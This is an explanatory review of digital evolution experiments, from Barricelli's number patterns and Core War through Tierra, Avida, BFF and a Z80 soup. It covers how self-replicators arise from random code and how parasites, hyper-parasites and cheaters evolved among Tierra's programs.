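# Digital evolution and artificial life experiments as evidence about what selection produces

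## What is a digital organism, and what does selection act on?

A digital organism is a computer program that copies itself, with errors, in a world where the copies compete for limited resources. Digital evolution is the study of how populations of these programs evolve. Since about 1990, biologists and computer scientists have run such programs, let them multiply for thousands of generations, and recorded what selection produced. This work is part of artificial life, a field that builds systems with some of the properties of living things in order to study those properties.

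Researchers use digital organisms partly because they evolve quickly. In *Avida*, a guide to the software of that name, Ofria and Wilke estimate that 10,000 digital organisms can go through 20,000 generations in a day on a desktop computer, while a similar experiment with bacteria took more than ten years. Researchers can also read every genome (the sequence of instructions that makes up an organism and that it copies to its offspring) without disturbing it, or undo one mutation to see what difference it made. The biologist Thomas Ray gave a more ambitious reason in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991). All known life descends from one origin, and he argued that biologists cannot tell from this single example which features belong to life in general and which are peculiar to Earth.

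### What evolution needs

The philosopher Daniel Dennett reduced the requirements for evolution to three: replication, variation and differential fitness. *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) starts from that list, as does most of the field. Replication means that things make copies of themselves. Variation means that the copies sometimes differ from the original and pass the difference on. Differential fitness means that variants differ in fitness, the expected rate at which an organism leaves offspring in its environment. Where all three hold, whatever leaves more copies becomes more common, whether the copies consist of DNA or computer code. Without variation there would be only clones, and if nothing limited survival and reproduction, mutation would produce what *Introduction to Digital Evolution*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of artificial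 life, calls "a really really big population of random organisms".

Programmers can supply the third condition in two ways. One is to write a fitness function, a score that determines which programs reproduce. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of software that controls a legged robot. Programmers measure how far each robot walks before it falls, breed from those that got farthest, and repeat. Horse breeders do much the same when they mate their fastest animals. The other way, called implicit selection, is to write no score and leave the programs to compete for memory and processor time. Programs that copy themselves more then become more common.

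A digital organism usually carries its own copying code, whereas in a genetic algorithm, the standard engineering method with a fitness function, the surrounding software copies the selected genomes, which are passive lists of values. The organism's copying code mutates like the rest of its genome, so a mutation can destroy or improve its ability to reproduce.

Ray thought the difference was decisive, and wrote that selection by a preset score "can never be as creative as natural selection". That was too strong, since Lehman and colleagues later collected surprises from both kinds of experiment. But Ray had a good point about where the standard of success comes from. The experimenter writes a fitness function and it stays fixed, whereas under implicit selection the other organisms are part of the environment, so what counts as success changes as they evolve.

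### From number patterns to Tierra and Avida

The experiments are nearly as old as the programmable computer. In the spring of 1953, at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, the mathematician Nils Aall Barricelli filled a row of 512 memory cells with numbers and gave them rules for reproduction. Ashford, Cvjetko and colleagues (2026) have since rerun his experiments in *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence*. In each generation, a number copied itself as many cells away as its own value, to the right if positive and to the left if negative. If it landed where another number had been a generation before, it made a further copy at a distance set by that other number. When two numbers collided in one cell, the rules either produced a changed number or wiped out both. Groups of numbers appeared that reproduced only as a group, and so did parasites. Barricelli's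 report came out in Italian in 1954 and in English as *Numerical Examples of Evolutionary Processes* (2026). Tim Taylor, who translated it with Giulia Bianchi, describes it in a *News archive* entry (2026) as the first published work on computational experiments in artificial life. Barricelli concluded that reproduction, mutation and survival of the fittest could not by themselves start a process like biological evolution, and that the replicators also had to form associations with one another. This is in some tension with Dennett's list, but the two views are compatible if the three conditions guarantee only that some evolution happens, and leave open whether it produces anything interesting.

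Tierra and Avida descend more directly from a game, Core War, which dates from 1984. Human players write programs in a small language called Redcode and load two of them into a circular memory of 8,000 addresses, after which the players cannot intervene. A referee program executes one instruction from each in turn. A program loses when it reaches an instruction that the machine cannot execute, typically because the opponent has overwritten it. Steen Rasmussen noticed that the most successful programs were those that copied themselves. In 1990 he built a version, Core World, in which the copy command sometimes wrote a random instruction, which supplied the variation that Core War lacked. But according to Ofria and Wilke, the programs copied code into one another until no working self-replicator was left. Ray's Tierra (1991) solved this by giving each program memory that others could not overwrite.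 In 1992 Christoph Adami began rewarding Tierra's programs with extra processor time for doing arithmetic. He ran into the system's limits, and in 1993 he built Avida with Charles Ofria and C. Titus Brown. Researchers still use and extend Avida. A group at Spain's national research council (CSIC), for example, describes on its *Avida* page the tools it has added for the coevolution of hosts and parasites.

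### The world of Tierra

Tierra is a computer that exists only as software. Ray designed it this way partly for safety, because self-copying programs that evolved in a real machine's code might become viruses that are hard to eradicate, whereas on a virtual machine they are only data. He also wanted to avoid the brittleness of ordinary machine languages, in which almost any random change to a working program breaks it, leaving almost no working variants for selection to act on.

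So Ray designed Tierra's language with mutation in mind. It has 32 instructions, each five bits long. In most machine languages, an instruction includes numbers, such as the address to jump to, and each possible number makes a different instruction that a mutation could produce. Ray estimated that Redcode's ten or so commands amount to about 100 billion instructions when counted this way. Tierra's instructions contain no numbers, so a program builds any number it uses by flipping and shifting bits in a register, a small piece of working memory inside the processor.

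Programs in Tierra refer to places in memory by template. Two of the 32 instructions do nothing when they run and serve as marks, 0 and 1. A jump followed by the marks 0001 sends execution to the nearest stretch of memory that contains the complementary pattern, 1110. Ray took the idea from proteins, which drift about until their complementary surfaces meet and fit. The search can extend beyond the program's own memory, and Ray generally let it run for 200 to 400 instructions in either direction, several times the length of a typical genome.

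A run starts with one hand-written ancestor of 80 instructions in a soup (the shared memory) with room for 60,000. The ancestor's code finds the templates at its two ends and subtracts one address from the other to get its own length. It then obtains a free block of that size and copies itself into the block one instruction at a time. When it executes a divide instruction, the copy receives a virtual processor and begins to run. The first replication takes 839 instructions, and each later one takes 813. After about 400,000 instructions, some 375 organisms and their half-finished offspring fill 80 per cent of the soup.

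All the organisms share one real processor. A routine called the slicer goes round a queue and lets each organism execute a small number of instructions. CPU time, the number of instructions an organism gets to execute, plays the role of energy, and the experimenter decides how the slicer divides it. If every organism gets an equal slice, selection favours short genomes because they have less to copy. If the slice grows in proportion to genome length, that advantage disappears, and if it grows faster still, selection favours large organisms. Ray wrote no fitness function, but he did choose the rules of this world, and those rules affect what evolves.

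A second routine, the reaper, kills organisms once the soup is 80 per cent full, taking whichever is at the top of another queue. New organisms join this queue at the bottom. An instruction that ends in an error generally moves its organism up one place, towards death, and successfully executing either of two difficult instructions can move it down one. Badly flawed programs therefore die young, and the others become more likely to die as they age. The reaper takes away the dead organism's processor and its claim to the memory, but leaves its code in the soup.

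In Tierra, an organism can write only in its own block of memory and in the one it has obtained for its offspring. Ray compared this protection to a semi-permeable cell membrane, because any organism can still read and execute its neighbours' code. The template search also extends beyond the organism's own block, so a program that has lost its copying routine can still reproduce by running another organism's, which is how Tierra's parasites arose.

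The system mutates the soup by flipping a random bit about once for every 10,000 instructions it executes, so that no organism can persist unchanged for ever. Copying causes mutations more often, with about one flipped bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, or an error in roughly 3 to 8 per cent of the 80-instruction ancestor's offspring. The processors also make occasional mistakes, such as adding two or nothing when an instruction should add one. These mistakes don't change any genome directly, but they can spoil a copy in progress.

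### The world of Avida

Each organism in Avida has a virtual processor and, unlike in Tierra, its own memory. It occupies one cell of a grid, which had 3,600 cells in the experiment by Lenski and colleagues. Its genome is a circular sequence drawn from 26 instructions. Addressing works by template as in Tierra, but the search stays inside the organism. When an organism divides, its offspring is placed at random in one of the eight neighbouring cells or in the parent's own, and replaces any organism already there. Avida therefore needs no reaper to make room once the grid is full. By default, organisms cannot read or write each other's code, so parasites like Tierra's cannot form unless the experimenter changes the settings.

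The ancestor in that experiment had 50 instructions, of which 15 did the copying and 35 did nothing. Each instruction had a 0.25 per cent chance of changing into another at random when copied, and each offspring had a 5 per cent chance of losing an instruction and a 5 per cent chance of gaining one. At this genome length, that comes to an average of 0.225 mutations per birth, or one for every four or five offspring, well above the rate in Tierra.

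Avida adds a way for organisms to gain CPU time. Organisms can take in and put out numbers, which are 32-bit strings. If the output is the correct result of one of nine logical operations on the input, the organism's merit goes up. An organism with twice the merit of its neighbour executes twice as many instructions in the same period. The simplest operations double merit, harder ones multiply it by 4, 8 or 16, and the hardest, EQU, multiplies it by 32. EQU compares two strings bit by bit. Each operation is rewarded only once in an organism's lifetime. Only one of the 26 instructions performs a logical operation, so organisms must build the other eight operations from it, and any method that gives the right output is rewarded.

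Taylor, in *Evolution in Virtual Worlds* (2017), contrasts Avida with Tierra, where reproductive success ultimately depends on how fast a program copies itself. Avida's reward table is partly a fitness function, since the experimenter chooses which tasks to reward. But the reward is only processor time, and an organism that performs all nine tasks but cannot copy itself leaves no offspring. Nobody assigns values to mutations, either. The same mutation can help in one genome and cripple another, and selection acts on what the whole program does.

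### Fitness as income divided by cost

Fitness in Avida follows from some simple bookkeeping. Energy comes in units that each pay for the execution of one instruction. An organism receives them at a rate proportional to its genome length, L, multiplied by its merit, M, which is the product of all the rewards it has earned and equals 1 if it has earned none. To make one offspring it must execute a certain number of instructions, G. The rate at which it produces offspring is the rate of income divided by the price of an offspring:

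fitness = (L × M) / G

The lab book for Avida-ED, a teaching version of the software, gives the same definition in words: energy acquisition rate divided by offspring cost. Genome length is in the numerator because long genomes take longer to copy, and without compensation they would lose to short ones almost regardless of what else they could do. Ray sometimes made time slices proportional to genome length for the same reason.

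The ancestor had 50 instructions, earned no rewards, and executed 189 instructions per offspring, so its fitness was 50 × 1 / 189, or about 0.265. Mutations in a descendant of the same length might turn some of the filler into code for a task rewarded with a factor of 2. If running that code lengthened the replication cycle from 189 instructions to 240, the descendant's fitness would be 50 × 2 / 240, or about 0.417, which is 1.575 times the ancestor's. It would remain fitter than the ancestor as long as its cycle stayed below 378 instructions, twice the original. If the task were not rewarded, the descendant with the 240-instruction cycle would have a fitness of 50 / 240, or about 0.208, a fifth below the ancestor's, and its line would most likely die out.

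The fitness formula compares genomes with their current competitors, so a fitter genome can spread without making the population as a whole more productive. Avida distributes a fixed total of energy, on average 30 instructions per organism in each unit of time, or update. At that rate, the ancestor reproduces every 6.3 updates. A lone mutant with doubled merit gets about 60 instructions per update and reproduces every 4 updates (after its first division, when Avida puts the new merit into effect). Its descendants spread. But once all 3,600 organisms perform the task, none has above-average merit, and each gets 30 instructions per update again. Each offspring then takes 8 updates, so the new population reproduces more slowly than the one it replaced.

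### An instance of evolution or a simulation of it?

Ray set out "to synthesize rather than simulate life", and *Introduction to Digital Evolution* defends that description by noting that nobody calls evolution in plants a simulation of evolution in animals. If Dennett's three conditions define evolution, this argument is hard to reject, because the programs do copy themselves, vary and compete. The philosopher of science Huneman argues that such runs can offer only candidate explanations of the living world, since any one process in nature is always mixed with many others. Pennock (2007), in *Models, simulations, instantiations, and evidence*, allows a run to be called either real evolution or a simulation, depending on which properties matter for the question. That seems right, since an Avida run is both a real case of natural selection and a very rough model of a bacterium. It can prove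 that selection is able to produce some outcome, but experiments on bacteria are needed to show whether selection did so in bacteria.

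## Can self-replicating programs arise from random code?

Runs of Tierra and Avida start from an ancestor that a person wrote, so they show what selection does with programs that already copy themselves, but not where the first self-replicator might come from. According to *Does self-replication imply evolvability?* (LaBar, Adami and Hintze, 2015), Avida's designers assumed that replicators were too rare to find by chance. Simple arithmetic seemed to support them. Ray's ancestor for Tierra was 80 instructions long, with 32 possible instructions at each position, so random code would match it about once in 10¹²⁰ attempts. Koza and Rice calculated this figure in their 1992 patent application, *Process for problem solving using spontaneously emergent self-replicating and self-improving entities*, and called such odds far too remote.

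The figure is right for that one design, but the chance of getting any replicator also depends on how many other designs would work, and nobody had counted them.

### Early searches

Koza's own experiments suggested that many random programs were self-replicators. *Spontaneous emergence of self-replicating and evolutionarily self-improving computer programs* (Koza, 1994) reports the experiments, and the patent describes them in detail. The programs were random trees of Lisp functions. These could include some logic functions and a function called EMIT, which carries a small template. When EMIT runs, it searches the population, starting with its own program, for a program whose top matches the template, and sends out a copy of that whole program. A random program is therefore a replicator if the template in its EMIT happens to match its own top. There were so many replicators that, together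 with a second function that made programs grow, they exhausted the computer's memory almost immediately.

Koza and Rice themselves pointed out that self-reproduction becomes trivial if the rules of a world are too powerful. They therefore split EMIT into two weaker functions, one that finds a program and one that copies it piece by piece. They also screened out replicators that were unsuitable for their experiments, such as those that multiplied too fast. About one random program in 38,000 passed. One in 350,000 passed a stricter screen, a rate based on a single find. When they split the copying function again, into separate steps for loading, storing and looping, they still found a replicator. For the evolution run with the two-part version of EMIT, however, they used a pool of 3,000 programs that they had modeled on the replicators they found, so that run did not go from random code to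 evolution without help.

A. N. Pargellis searched for replicators in a system called Amoeba, whose memory starts filled with random instructions. *Self-Replicators Emerge from a Self-Organizing Prebiotic Computer World* (Greenbaum and Pargellis, 2017) describes a version with changes that researchers had expected to make a chance replicator highly unlikely. Replicators appeared anyway, because the memory did not stay random. Some instructions became more common than others, then short sequences spread, and some of these combined into a replicator. The odds of a replicator arising in uniformly random code are therefore a poor estimate of the odds in a world where fragments of code can already multiply.

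### Counting the replicators in Avida

Adami and LaBar (2015), in *From Entropy to Information*, used Avida to measure the odds that a random program can replicate itself. They tested a billion random genomes of 15 instructions and found 58 replicators, or one in 17 million. Finding a specific replicator is far less likely. One of the standard hand-written ancestors is also 15 instructions long, and a random genome has a 1 in 26¹⁵ chance of matching it. A thousand processors testing a million genomes a second each would need about 50,000 years to find it.

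*Origin of Life in a Digital Microcosm* (C G, LaBar and colleagues, 2017) reports a complete count of replicators among the shortest genomes. No sequence of seven instructions could replicate. Of the 26⁸ (about 209 billion) sequences of eight instructions, 914 could. A random eight-instruction genome therefore has a 4.4 × 10⁻⁹ probability of being a replicator, or one in 228 million, which is about the chance of guessing six instructions in a row.

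All 914 replicators contain the three instructions that obtain memory for the offspring, copy an instruction into it and divide. By simple counting, about 3 billion of the 209 billion sequences contain all three. Only one in 3.3 million of those is a replicator, so most of the difficulty lies in arranging the three instructions and filling the other five places with suitable ones.

The replicators fall into two types that copy themselves in different ways, and no series of single mutations leads from one type to the other without passing through a genome that cannot replicate. When C G and colleagues evolved each replicator separately, only one type evolved the ability to perform any of Avida's rewarded logic operations. They also put ten copies of each of the 914 replicators into one world and repeated this 200 times. In 131 of the runs, the most common genome at the end descended from one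 of the three replicators that were fittest at the start. The first replicator to appear may therefore limit all later evolution if replicators arise rarely, but chance matters less if they arise often and compete with each other.

### The BFF soup

The Avida count tested each genome alone, but in *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) let random programs rewrite one another. They used BFF, an extension of the deliberately tiny programming language Brainfuck. Their population held 131,072 tapes of 64 random bytes each. Ten of a byte's 256 possible values are BFF instructions. Four instructions move one of two heads a step along the tape, two add or subtract one from the byte under a head, two copy a byte from one head's position to the other's, and two mark the ends of a loop. The other values do nothing when the processor reaches them.

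In each round, or epoch, the computer draws pairs of tapes at random. It joins the two tapes end to end and runs the 128 bytes as a single program, starting from the left, until the program ends or has read 8,192 characters. Instructions and data occupy the same tape, so the program can overwrite any part of itself, and code from one tape can change the other. The computer then cuts the joined tape in the middle and returns both halves to the soup. There is no fitness function, and the number of tapes never changes. But if code on the left-hand tape copies that tape over the right-hand one, the soup gains a copy of it.

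One replicator that arose this way was a short loop. On each pass it copied one byte, then moved the read head one step forward and the write head one step back. This wrote the program onto the other tape in reverse, but the program was a palindrome, so the reversed copy matched the original.

Such a replicator is hard to spot among 131,072 tapes, but its spread is easy to detect by compressing the soup. Random bytes hardly compress at all, whereas a file made of thousands of copies of one tape shrinks to almost nothing. Compressed size alone would not distinguish a replicator from a soup that had filled up with a single byte value, so Agüera y Arcas and colleagues defined a measure called higher-order entropy:

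higher-order entropy = H − K / n

Here n is the number of bytes in the soup, and H is its Shannon entropy, the average information per byte based only on how common each value is. K is the Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints the whole soup. Nobody can compute K in general, so the experiments used the compressed size instead. The difference is the information that comes from relations between bytes.

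In a fresh soup, all 256 values are about equally common, so H is about 8 bits. K / n is also about 8 because the soup doesn't compress, so higher-order entropy, the difference between the two, is close to zero. Suppose copies of one tape then take over, and this tape contains 16 different values, each four times. H falls to 4 bits, but K / n falls almost to zero because the compressor stores the tape only once, so higher-order entropy rises to about 4. In a soup of only zeros, H and K / n are both about zero, so higher-order entropy is too.

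By this measure, replicators came to dominate 40 per cent of 1,000 soups within 16,000 epochs, and did so about as often without random mutation. Chance arrangements in the starting tapes could not explain the result either, since replicators came to dominate only 3 of 1,000 soups in short runs of 128 epochs. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that replicators arise mainly because programs modify themselves and one another.

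Higher-order entropy rises only after a replicator has spread, which weakens this argument. When the researchers planted a working replicator in a random soup, it took over within 128 epochs only 22 per cent of the time. A replicator can easily be destroyed before it spreads, because half the time it is the right-hand tape of its pair and the other tape's code runs first. So the 2024 experiments could not count replicators that appeared and then vanished.

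### First appearance and takeover

Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026) separated the two events in *BFF*. Two of them, Versari and Agüera y Arcas, had also worked on the 2024 paper. They built a detector that pairs a program with random noise, runs the pair, then pairs the offspring with new noise, continuing for five generations. It does this along nine separate lines of descent and compares the results. A program counts as a replicator if at least 48 of its 64 byte positions survive consistently, since a replicator may leave a few unimportant bytes uncopied.

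They used this detector to compare the soup with a search that generated random tapes and tested each one, without letting the programs interact.

| Where the tapes come from | Average number tested before the first replicator |
|---|---|
| BFF soup | 5 million |
| Random bytes, all values equally likely | 29 million |
| Random bytes, in the proportions that BFF programs write shortly before a takeover | 1.7 million |
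| Random bytes, half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the value 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 |

The value 64 helps because it makes it easier for the two heads to start exactly one tape length apart, at the same place on each tape, so a program can copy itself without first lining them up.

Generating new tapes changes far more bytes than a BFF interaction, which in this version alters 1 to 2 per cent of them. Knierim and colleagues therefore also tried mutating the tapes, giving each byte a small chance of changing before they tested the tapes again. With a chance of 1 in 50 per byte and their best distribution of byte values, the first replicator appeared after 520,000 tests. With all byte values equally likely, it took 200 million tests, 40 times as many as with BFF.

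The experimenters concluded that interaction in BFF is not an unusually powerful way to search for replicators. That seems right, but random search did better only after they chose good proportions of byte values, which required knowing which values were instructions. The BFF soup starts with uniformly random bytes and reaches useful proportions without that help, much as Amoeba does in its first phase. This is a modest advantage, since choosing each byte by a coin toss between instructions and other values works better.

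A second set of experiments tested whether BFF builds replicators in stages, by joining pieces that earlier programs had already joined. Knierim and colleagues defined a merger as a program copying two or more neighbouring bytes that no program had copied together before. For each merger, they counted the levels of earlier mergers behind it and the separate strings that had gone into it. If either count exceeded a set limit, they cancelled the interaction and restored both tapes.

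Replicators still appeared, and a limit as low as two delayed them only somewhat. Even when the experimenters cancelled every interaction that copied anything, so that tapes could change only by adding or subtracting one, 40 per cent of runs produced a replicator within 50 million epochs. But the limits stopped replicators from taking over the soup. A replicator therefore needs interaction to spread, because it has to write on other tapes, but a first replicator can appear without it. Interaction is still one way to find replicators, so the 2024 result that they arise without mutation stands.

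### Copying and arithmetic from the same bytes

A BFF replicator only copies itself. In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) asked whether replication and a useful ability could evolve together from random code. They used machine code for the Z80, a real 8-bit microprocessor in which Agüera y Arcas and colleagues had already seen replicators arise. They started with 524,288 random 32-byte programs, divided among 32 grids. Each grid had its own polynomial for programs to calculate. Eighteen were linear, such as n + 1, ten were quadratic and four were cubic. The Z80 has no multiplication instruction, so the harder polynomials required loops of repeated addition.

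In every epoch, each program had a 1 in 64 chance of having one random byte changed. The computer then drew pairs of programs and ran the first of each pair on its own with three different inputs. If all three answers were right, the pair interacted with a probability close to 1, reduced slightly for each instruction the first program had used. Otherwise, the probability was 0.3. The partner was usually a neighbour, but 5 per cent of the time it could come from any grid. As in BFF, the computer joined the two programs, ran them and split the result. Correct answers therefore gave a program more chances to replicate, but it still had to do the copying itself.

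Replication and arithmetic evolved together. Over a million epochs, most of the 2,000 runs solved the linear tasks, about 50 to 60 per cent solved a given quadratic task, and 4 to 7 per cent solved a given cubic task. A task counted as solved when a tenth of the programs on its grid gave correct answers for all 16 possible inputs. One program that evolved to compute n + 1 used only nine of its 32 bytes. It copied those nine bytes to its partner, added one to the input, put the result in the output register and halted.

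The tasks also affected how programs copied themselves. The first replicators to spread were chains of instruction pairs, each of which wrote two bytes to the partner. A chain needed the whole 32-byte tape, which left no room for arithmetic, and the number of solved tasks fell as these replicators spread. Replicators built around LDIR, a single Z80 instruction that copies a block of memory, later replaced the chains and freed most of the tape. This also happened in runs without tasks, but more slowly. When Cicala and colleagues disabled LDIR and two related instructions, programs evolved a loop around an instruction that copies one byte at a time. These loops consistently took over in runs with tasks, but had not done so after ten million epochs in runs without them.

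Across 800 runs, a higher penalty on computing time led programs to use fewer steps in the test (a rank correlation of −0.61), mostly because they evolved to halt as soon as they had the answer. In a minority of runs, programs halted early only during the test. They distinguished the test from an interaction by using the register that holds the test input, which always contains zero during an interaction.

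The hard tasks also required some exchange between grids. Without any exchange, the populations solved only linear tasks, and when half of all partners came from anywhere in the population, they did worse on the harder tasks. A larger population did not make up for isolation. Cicala and colleagues gave single tasks a population 32 times larger than one grid, and these isolated populations solved at most 15 tasks in total. Programs that could do a simpler task had apparently served as starting points for harder ones.

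Populations that had to evolve their own copying were no better at arithmetic than populations whose programs the system copied for them, though they reached their solutions in a wider range of ways. When the system did the copying, more than 96 per cent of runs on average solved a given quadratic, and 21 to 31 per cent solved a given cubic.

### How much the language supplies

In each of these systems, the language already contains a way to copy. Koza's EMIT copies an entire program, LDIR copies a block of memory, and the copy instructions of Avida and BFF copy a single instruction or byte. Adami and LaBar noted that replicators would be very easy to find if a single letter of a genome meant "replicate the entire sequence it is in". One of the languages that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues tested, a version of Forth, comes close to this, because one byte can copy itself on to the other tape.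 Replicators took over almost all the Forth soups within 1,000 epochs. The odds in Avida also depend on the version of its instruction set. LaBar, Adami and Hintze found replicators among random sequences with the current set, and noted that it had changed since 1993.

SUBLEQ, at the other extreme, is a language whose only instruction subtracts one number from another and jumps if the result is zero or less. It can express any computation, but a program has to build copying out of subtractions. The shortest replicator that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues could write took 60 bytes, or 25 in a variant they designed to make replication easier. A minimal copying loop in BFF takes four bytes. Random SUBLEQ soups produced no replicator in billions of executions. A replicator that the researchers planted often took over quickly, so selection would have worked in these soups if a replicator had arisen.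 The researchers suspect that the length of the shortest replicator is the main factor in whether one arises, though not the only one. A copy instruction makes that replicator shorter.

A system that can carry out every possible computation may still not support self-replication, even though a program in it can print its own text. Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová (2025) proved this in *Self-replication and Computational Universality* by constructing a cellular automaton, a row of cells that change state according to the states of their neighbours, in which moving heads act as general-purpose computers. Each head marks the cells it has visited, and any head that enters another's marked cells stops permanently. A single head can carry out any computation, but no information passes between heads, and no active pattern can multiply without limit. Replication therefore also requires that a program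 be able to write working code into space that other programs can occupy. BFF gives every program this ability from the start by joining two tapes.

In a digital world with a copy instruction and space to write, random code produces a self-replicator within thousands to hundreds of millions of attempts, depending on the language, so the first replicator need not be an extraordinary accident. The experiments do not explain how easy copying arises, and they give no rate for chemistry, where nobody designed the instruction set. C G and colleagues expect that the first biochemical replicators were probably rarer among random molecules than replicators are among Avida's short genomes.

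## How did parasites and cheaters evolve in Tierra?

A Tierra run starts with a program that can only copy itself. Thomas Ray wrote it to debug the simulator and gave it no means of interacting with other programs. But over about a billion executed instructions, its descendants evolved into parasites, hosts that resisted parasites, hyper-parasites that took over parasites' processors, organisms that could replicate only in groups, and cheaters that exploited those groups. In *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, Ray traced most of these steps to particular changes in the code.

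Tierra names each genotype, or distinct genome, by its length in instructions and a three-letter code for its order of appearance. The ancestor is 80aaa, and the first genotype with 45 instructions is 45aaa.

### A parasite from one flipped bit

The ancestor measures itself and obtains memory for an offspring, then calls a separate copy procedure. Of its 80 instructions, 48 are the marks 0 and 1, which programs search for. The pattern 1111 marks the ancestor's beginning, 1110 marks its end, and 1100 marks the start of the copy procedure.

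The patterns 1100 and 1110 differ by a single mark, and in the copy procedure that mark is instruction 42. If a mutation flips the instruction's lowest bit, the 0 becomes a 1, and the copy procedure starts with the pattern that marks the end of the program. A program with this mutation searches forward for its end, stops at the start of the copy procedure instead, and calculates its length as 45. It then obtains space for 45 instructions and copies its first 45 there, so its offspring has no copy procedure.

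That offspring, 45aaa, cannot replicate alone. But when it calls the copy procedure, the search for 1100 continues into neighbouring memory. If a host is within range, the parasite's processor jumps to the host's code and runs it. The processor's registers still contain the parasite's address and length, so the host's code copies the parasite. The procedure ends by returning the processor to where the call was made, in the parasite's own code, and the parasite then divides.

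This mutation should turn up regularly. At Ray's usual rates of copying error, one particular bit flips about once in 5,000 to 12,500 births. The ancestor executes 813 instructions per birth, so a soup should produce this mutant every 4 to 10 million instructions. Other mutations can also make a program misjudge its length. Ray reported that parasites typically began to appear within the first few million instructions.

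The parasite replicates faster because it has less to copy. The ancestor's copy loop executes ten instructions for each one it copies, so copying the ancestor's 80 instructions takes about 800 and copying the parasite's 45 takes about 450. The rest of the ancestor's cycle takes about 13 more. If the same is true for the parasite, the totals are 813 and 463, and with equal time slices the parasite produces seven offspring in the time the ancestor produces four. If slices are proportional to length, the parasite gets 45/80 as much CPU time as the ancestor, and the two replicate at almost the same rate.

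A parasite does not directly harm the host whose code it runs, because it uses its own processor and writes to its own memory. Ray stated that the parasite harms its host only by competing with it, and *Digital Evolution as a Complex System* (Ray, 1994) calls the relationship commensal, meaning that one partner benefits without directly harming the other. A tapeworm, by contrast, takes food from its host. The competition can still be severe, because hosts and parasites need space in the same soup and the parasites fill it faster.

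### Why the parasites do not take over

A parasite that replicates nearly twice as fast as its host would soon replace the host if it did not need hosts nearby. If only 30 hosts are left, scattered at random through a soup of 60,000 instructions, and the parasite can search 400 instructions in each direction, the upper end of Ray's usual range, it has about a one in three chance of finding a copy procedure. With 375 hosts, the number that fills a soup at the start of a run, the chance is over 99 per cent.

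When a parasite fails to find a host's copy procedure, the resulting error moves it towards death in the reaper's queue. Parasites therefore die off when hosts are scarce. This frees space for the hosts, and as they recover, parasites find copy procedures again. When Ray put the parasite 45aaa and the ancestor in one soup, their numbers rose and fell in a repeating cycle. The Lotka-Volterra equations describe the same pattern in ecology, where predators multiply when prey are common and starve after making them scarce.

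Ray switched off mutation for these experiments, but that alone did not stop evolution, because parasites copy inaccurately and move pieces of code between genomes. He thought this was probably because they cannot distinguish living code from dead or half-copied code. He also had to require every organism to produce exact copies of itself.

### From resistance to cheating

Some organisms with 79 instructions resisted the parasite. When Ray placed one 45aaa parasite between two 79aab organisms, the parasite reproduced a little before it died out. In runs with mutation, hosts of this length dominated for long periods, while parasites kept appearing but failed to spread. Ray did not explain the resistance in his early papers. In 1994 he wrote that parasites could overcome it by measuring themselves again before each replication, which suggests that the resistant hosts' code left the parasite's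 registers with the wrong address or length.

One parasite, 51aao, could live on 79aab. It descended in one step from 45aaa, with seven new instructions in place of instruction 39. A flipped bit cannot insert instructions, and Ray did not know where the seven came from, although the parasites' mixing of code is an obvious candidate. When he put 51aao in a soup with 79aab, their populations cycled as those of 45aaa and the ancestor had. He also tested the 14 earlier genotypes of the same length, and none could invade.

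Other hosts evolved to exploit the parasites. The hyper-parasite 80gai differs from the ancestor in 19 instructions, which produce two important changes. Its copy procedure jumps to its own reproduction loop instead of returning the processor to the code that called it. After each replication, it also measures itself again and stores the result in the registers. A parasite that calls this procedure gets one copy of itself. The parasite's processor then stays in the hyper-parasite's code, picks up the hyper-parasite's address and length, and makes hyper-parasites from then on.

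Hyper-parasites take CPU time from parasites, whereas the parasite 45aaa had taken none from its host. Hyper-parasites can also replicate without parasites, so they do not decline when parasites become scarce. They drove the parasites to extinction and left a population of closely related organisms.

In these populations Ray found organisms he called social, such as 61acg. When 61acg goes back to measure itself, it jumps to a pattern at the end of its genome instead of the beginning. If a similar organism lies directly before it in memory, the search finds the pattern in that neighbour's tail. The processor then runs off the end of the neighbour and into the beginning of 61acg. Without a suitable neighbour, 61acg cannot replicate.

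Ray thought the advantage of this arrangement was a shorter genome. The social organisms were 24 per cent shorter than the ancestor, partly because their patterns had three marks instead of four. Three marks allow only eight patterns, and borrowing a neighbour's pattern let the organisms use some patterns for two purposes. Ray also noted that neighbours were closely related, which made it more likely that the organism next door had the right pattern in the right place. But the organisms cooperate only in the sense that each needs the others. The neighbour loses nothing when another processor passes through its last few instructions, so there is no sacrifice for selection to compensate for.

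Ray made another kind of mutual dependence by hand. He cut the ancestor into two overlapping programs, one of 46 instructions and one of 64, and neither could replicate without the other. The pair was stable, but he did not know whether such pairs ever evolved.

A cheater of only 27 instructions, 27aab, could exploit groups of social organisms by lying between two members. When a processor ran off the end of the first member, it entered the cheater instead of the second member. The cheater's code put its own address and length into the registers, then sent the processor into the second member, past the point where that organism would have measured itself. The social organism then used its own CPU time to copy the cheater. Hyper-parasites had exploited parasites in the same way, by replacing the address and length that determine what a processor copies.

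### How strong is the evidence for this sequence?

Ray read the code of these organisms and ran several of them against each other, so there is little reason to doubt that the mechanisms work as he described. The evidence that selection tends to produce them in this order is much weaker, because he did not report how many runs reached each stage. In *Digital Evolution as a Complex System*, he wrote that immunity evolved "in some runs" and that hosts "sometimes" went on to become hyper-parasites.

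One of Ray's collections also suggests that the later stages were uncommon. Over several days, Tierra saved 29,275 genotypes that had replicated. Of these, 191 had 45 instructions, only one had 61, and none had fewer than 34. Parasites are therefore easier to find in the collection than social organisms or cheaters, although it is not a fair sample of worlds that favour short genomes, since it also includes a few genomes of more than 10,000 instructions.

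*Complexity of Networks (reprise)* (2009) points out that Tierra recorded whether an organism had used another's genome, but not which one. Researchers therefore had to work out who exploited whom afterwards, by running saved genotypes in pairs. These runs show what two organisms can do to each other, but not how often they did it in the original soup.

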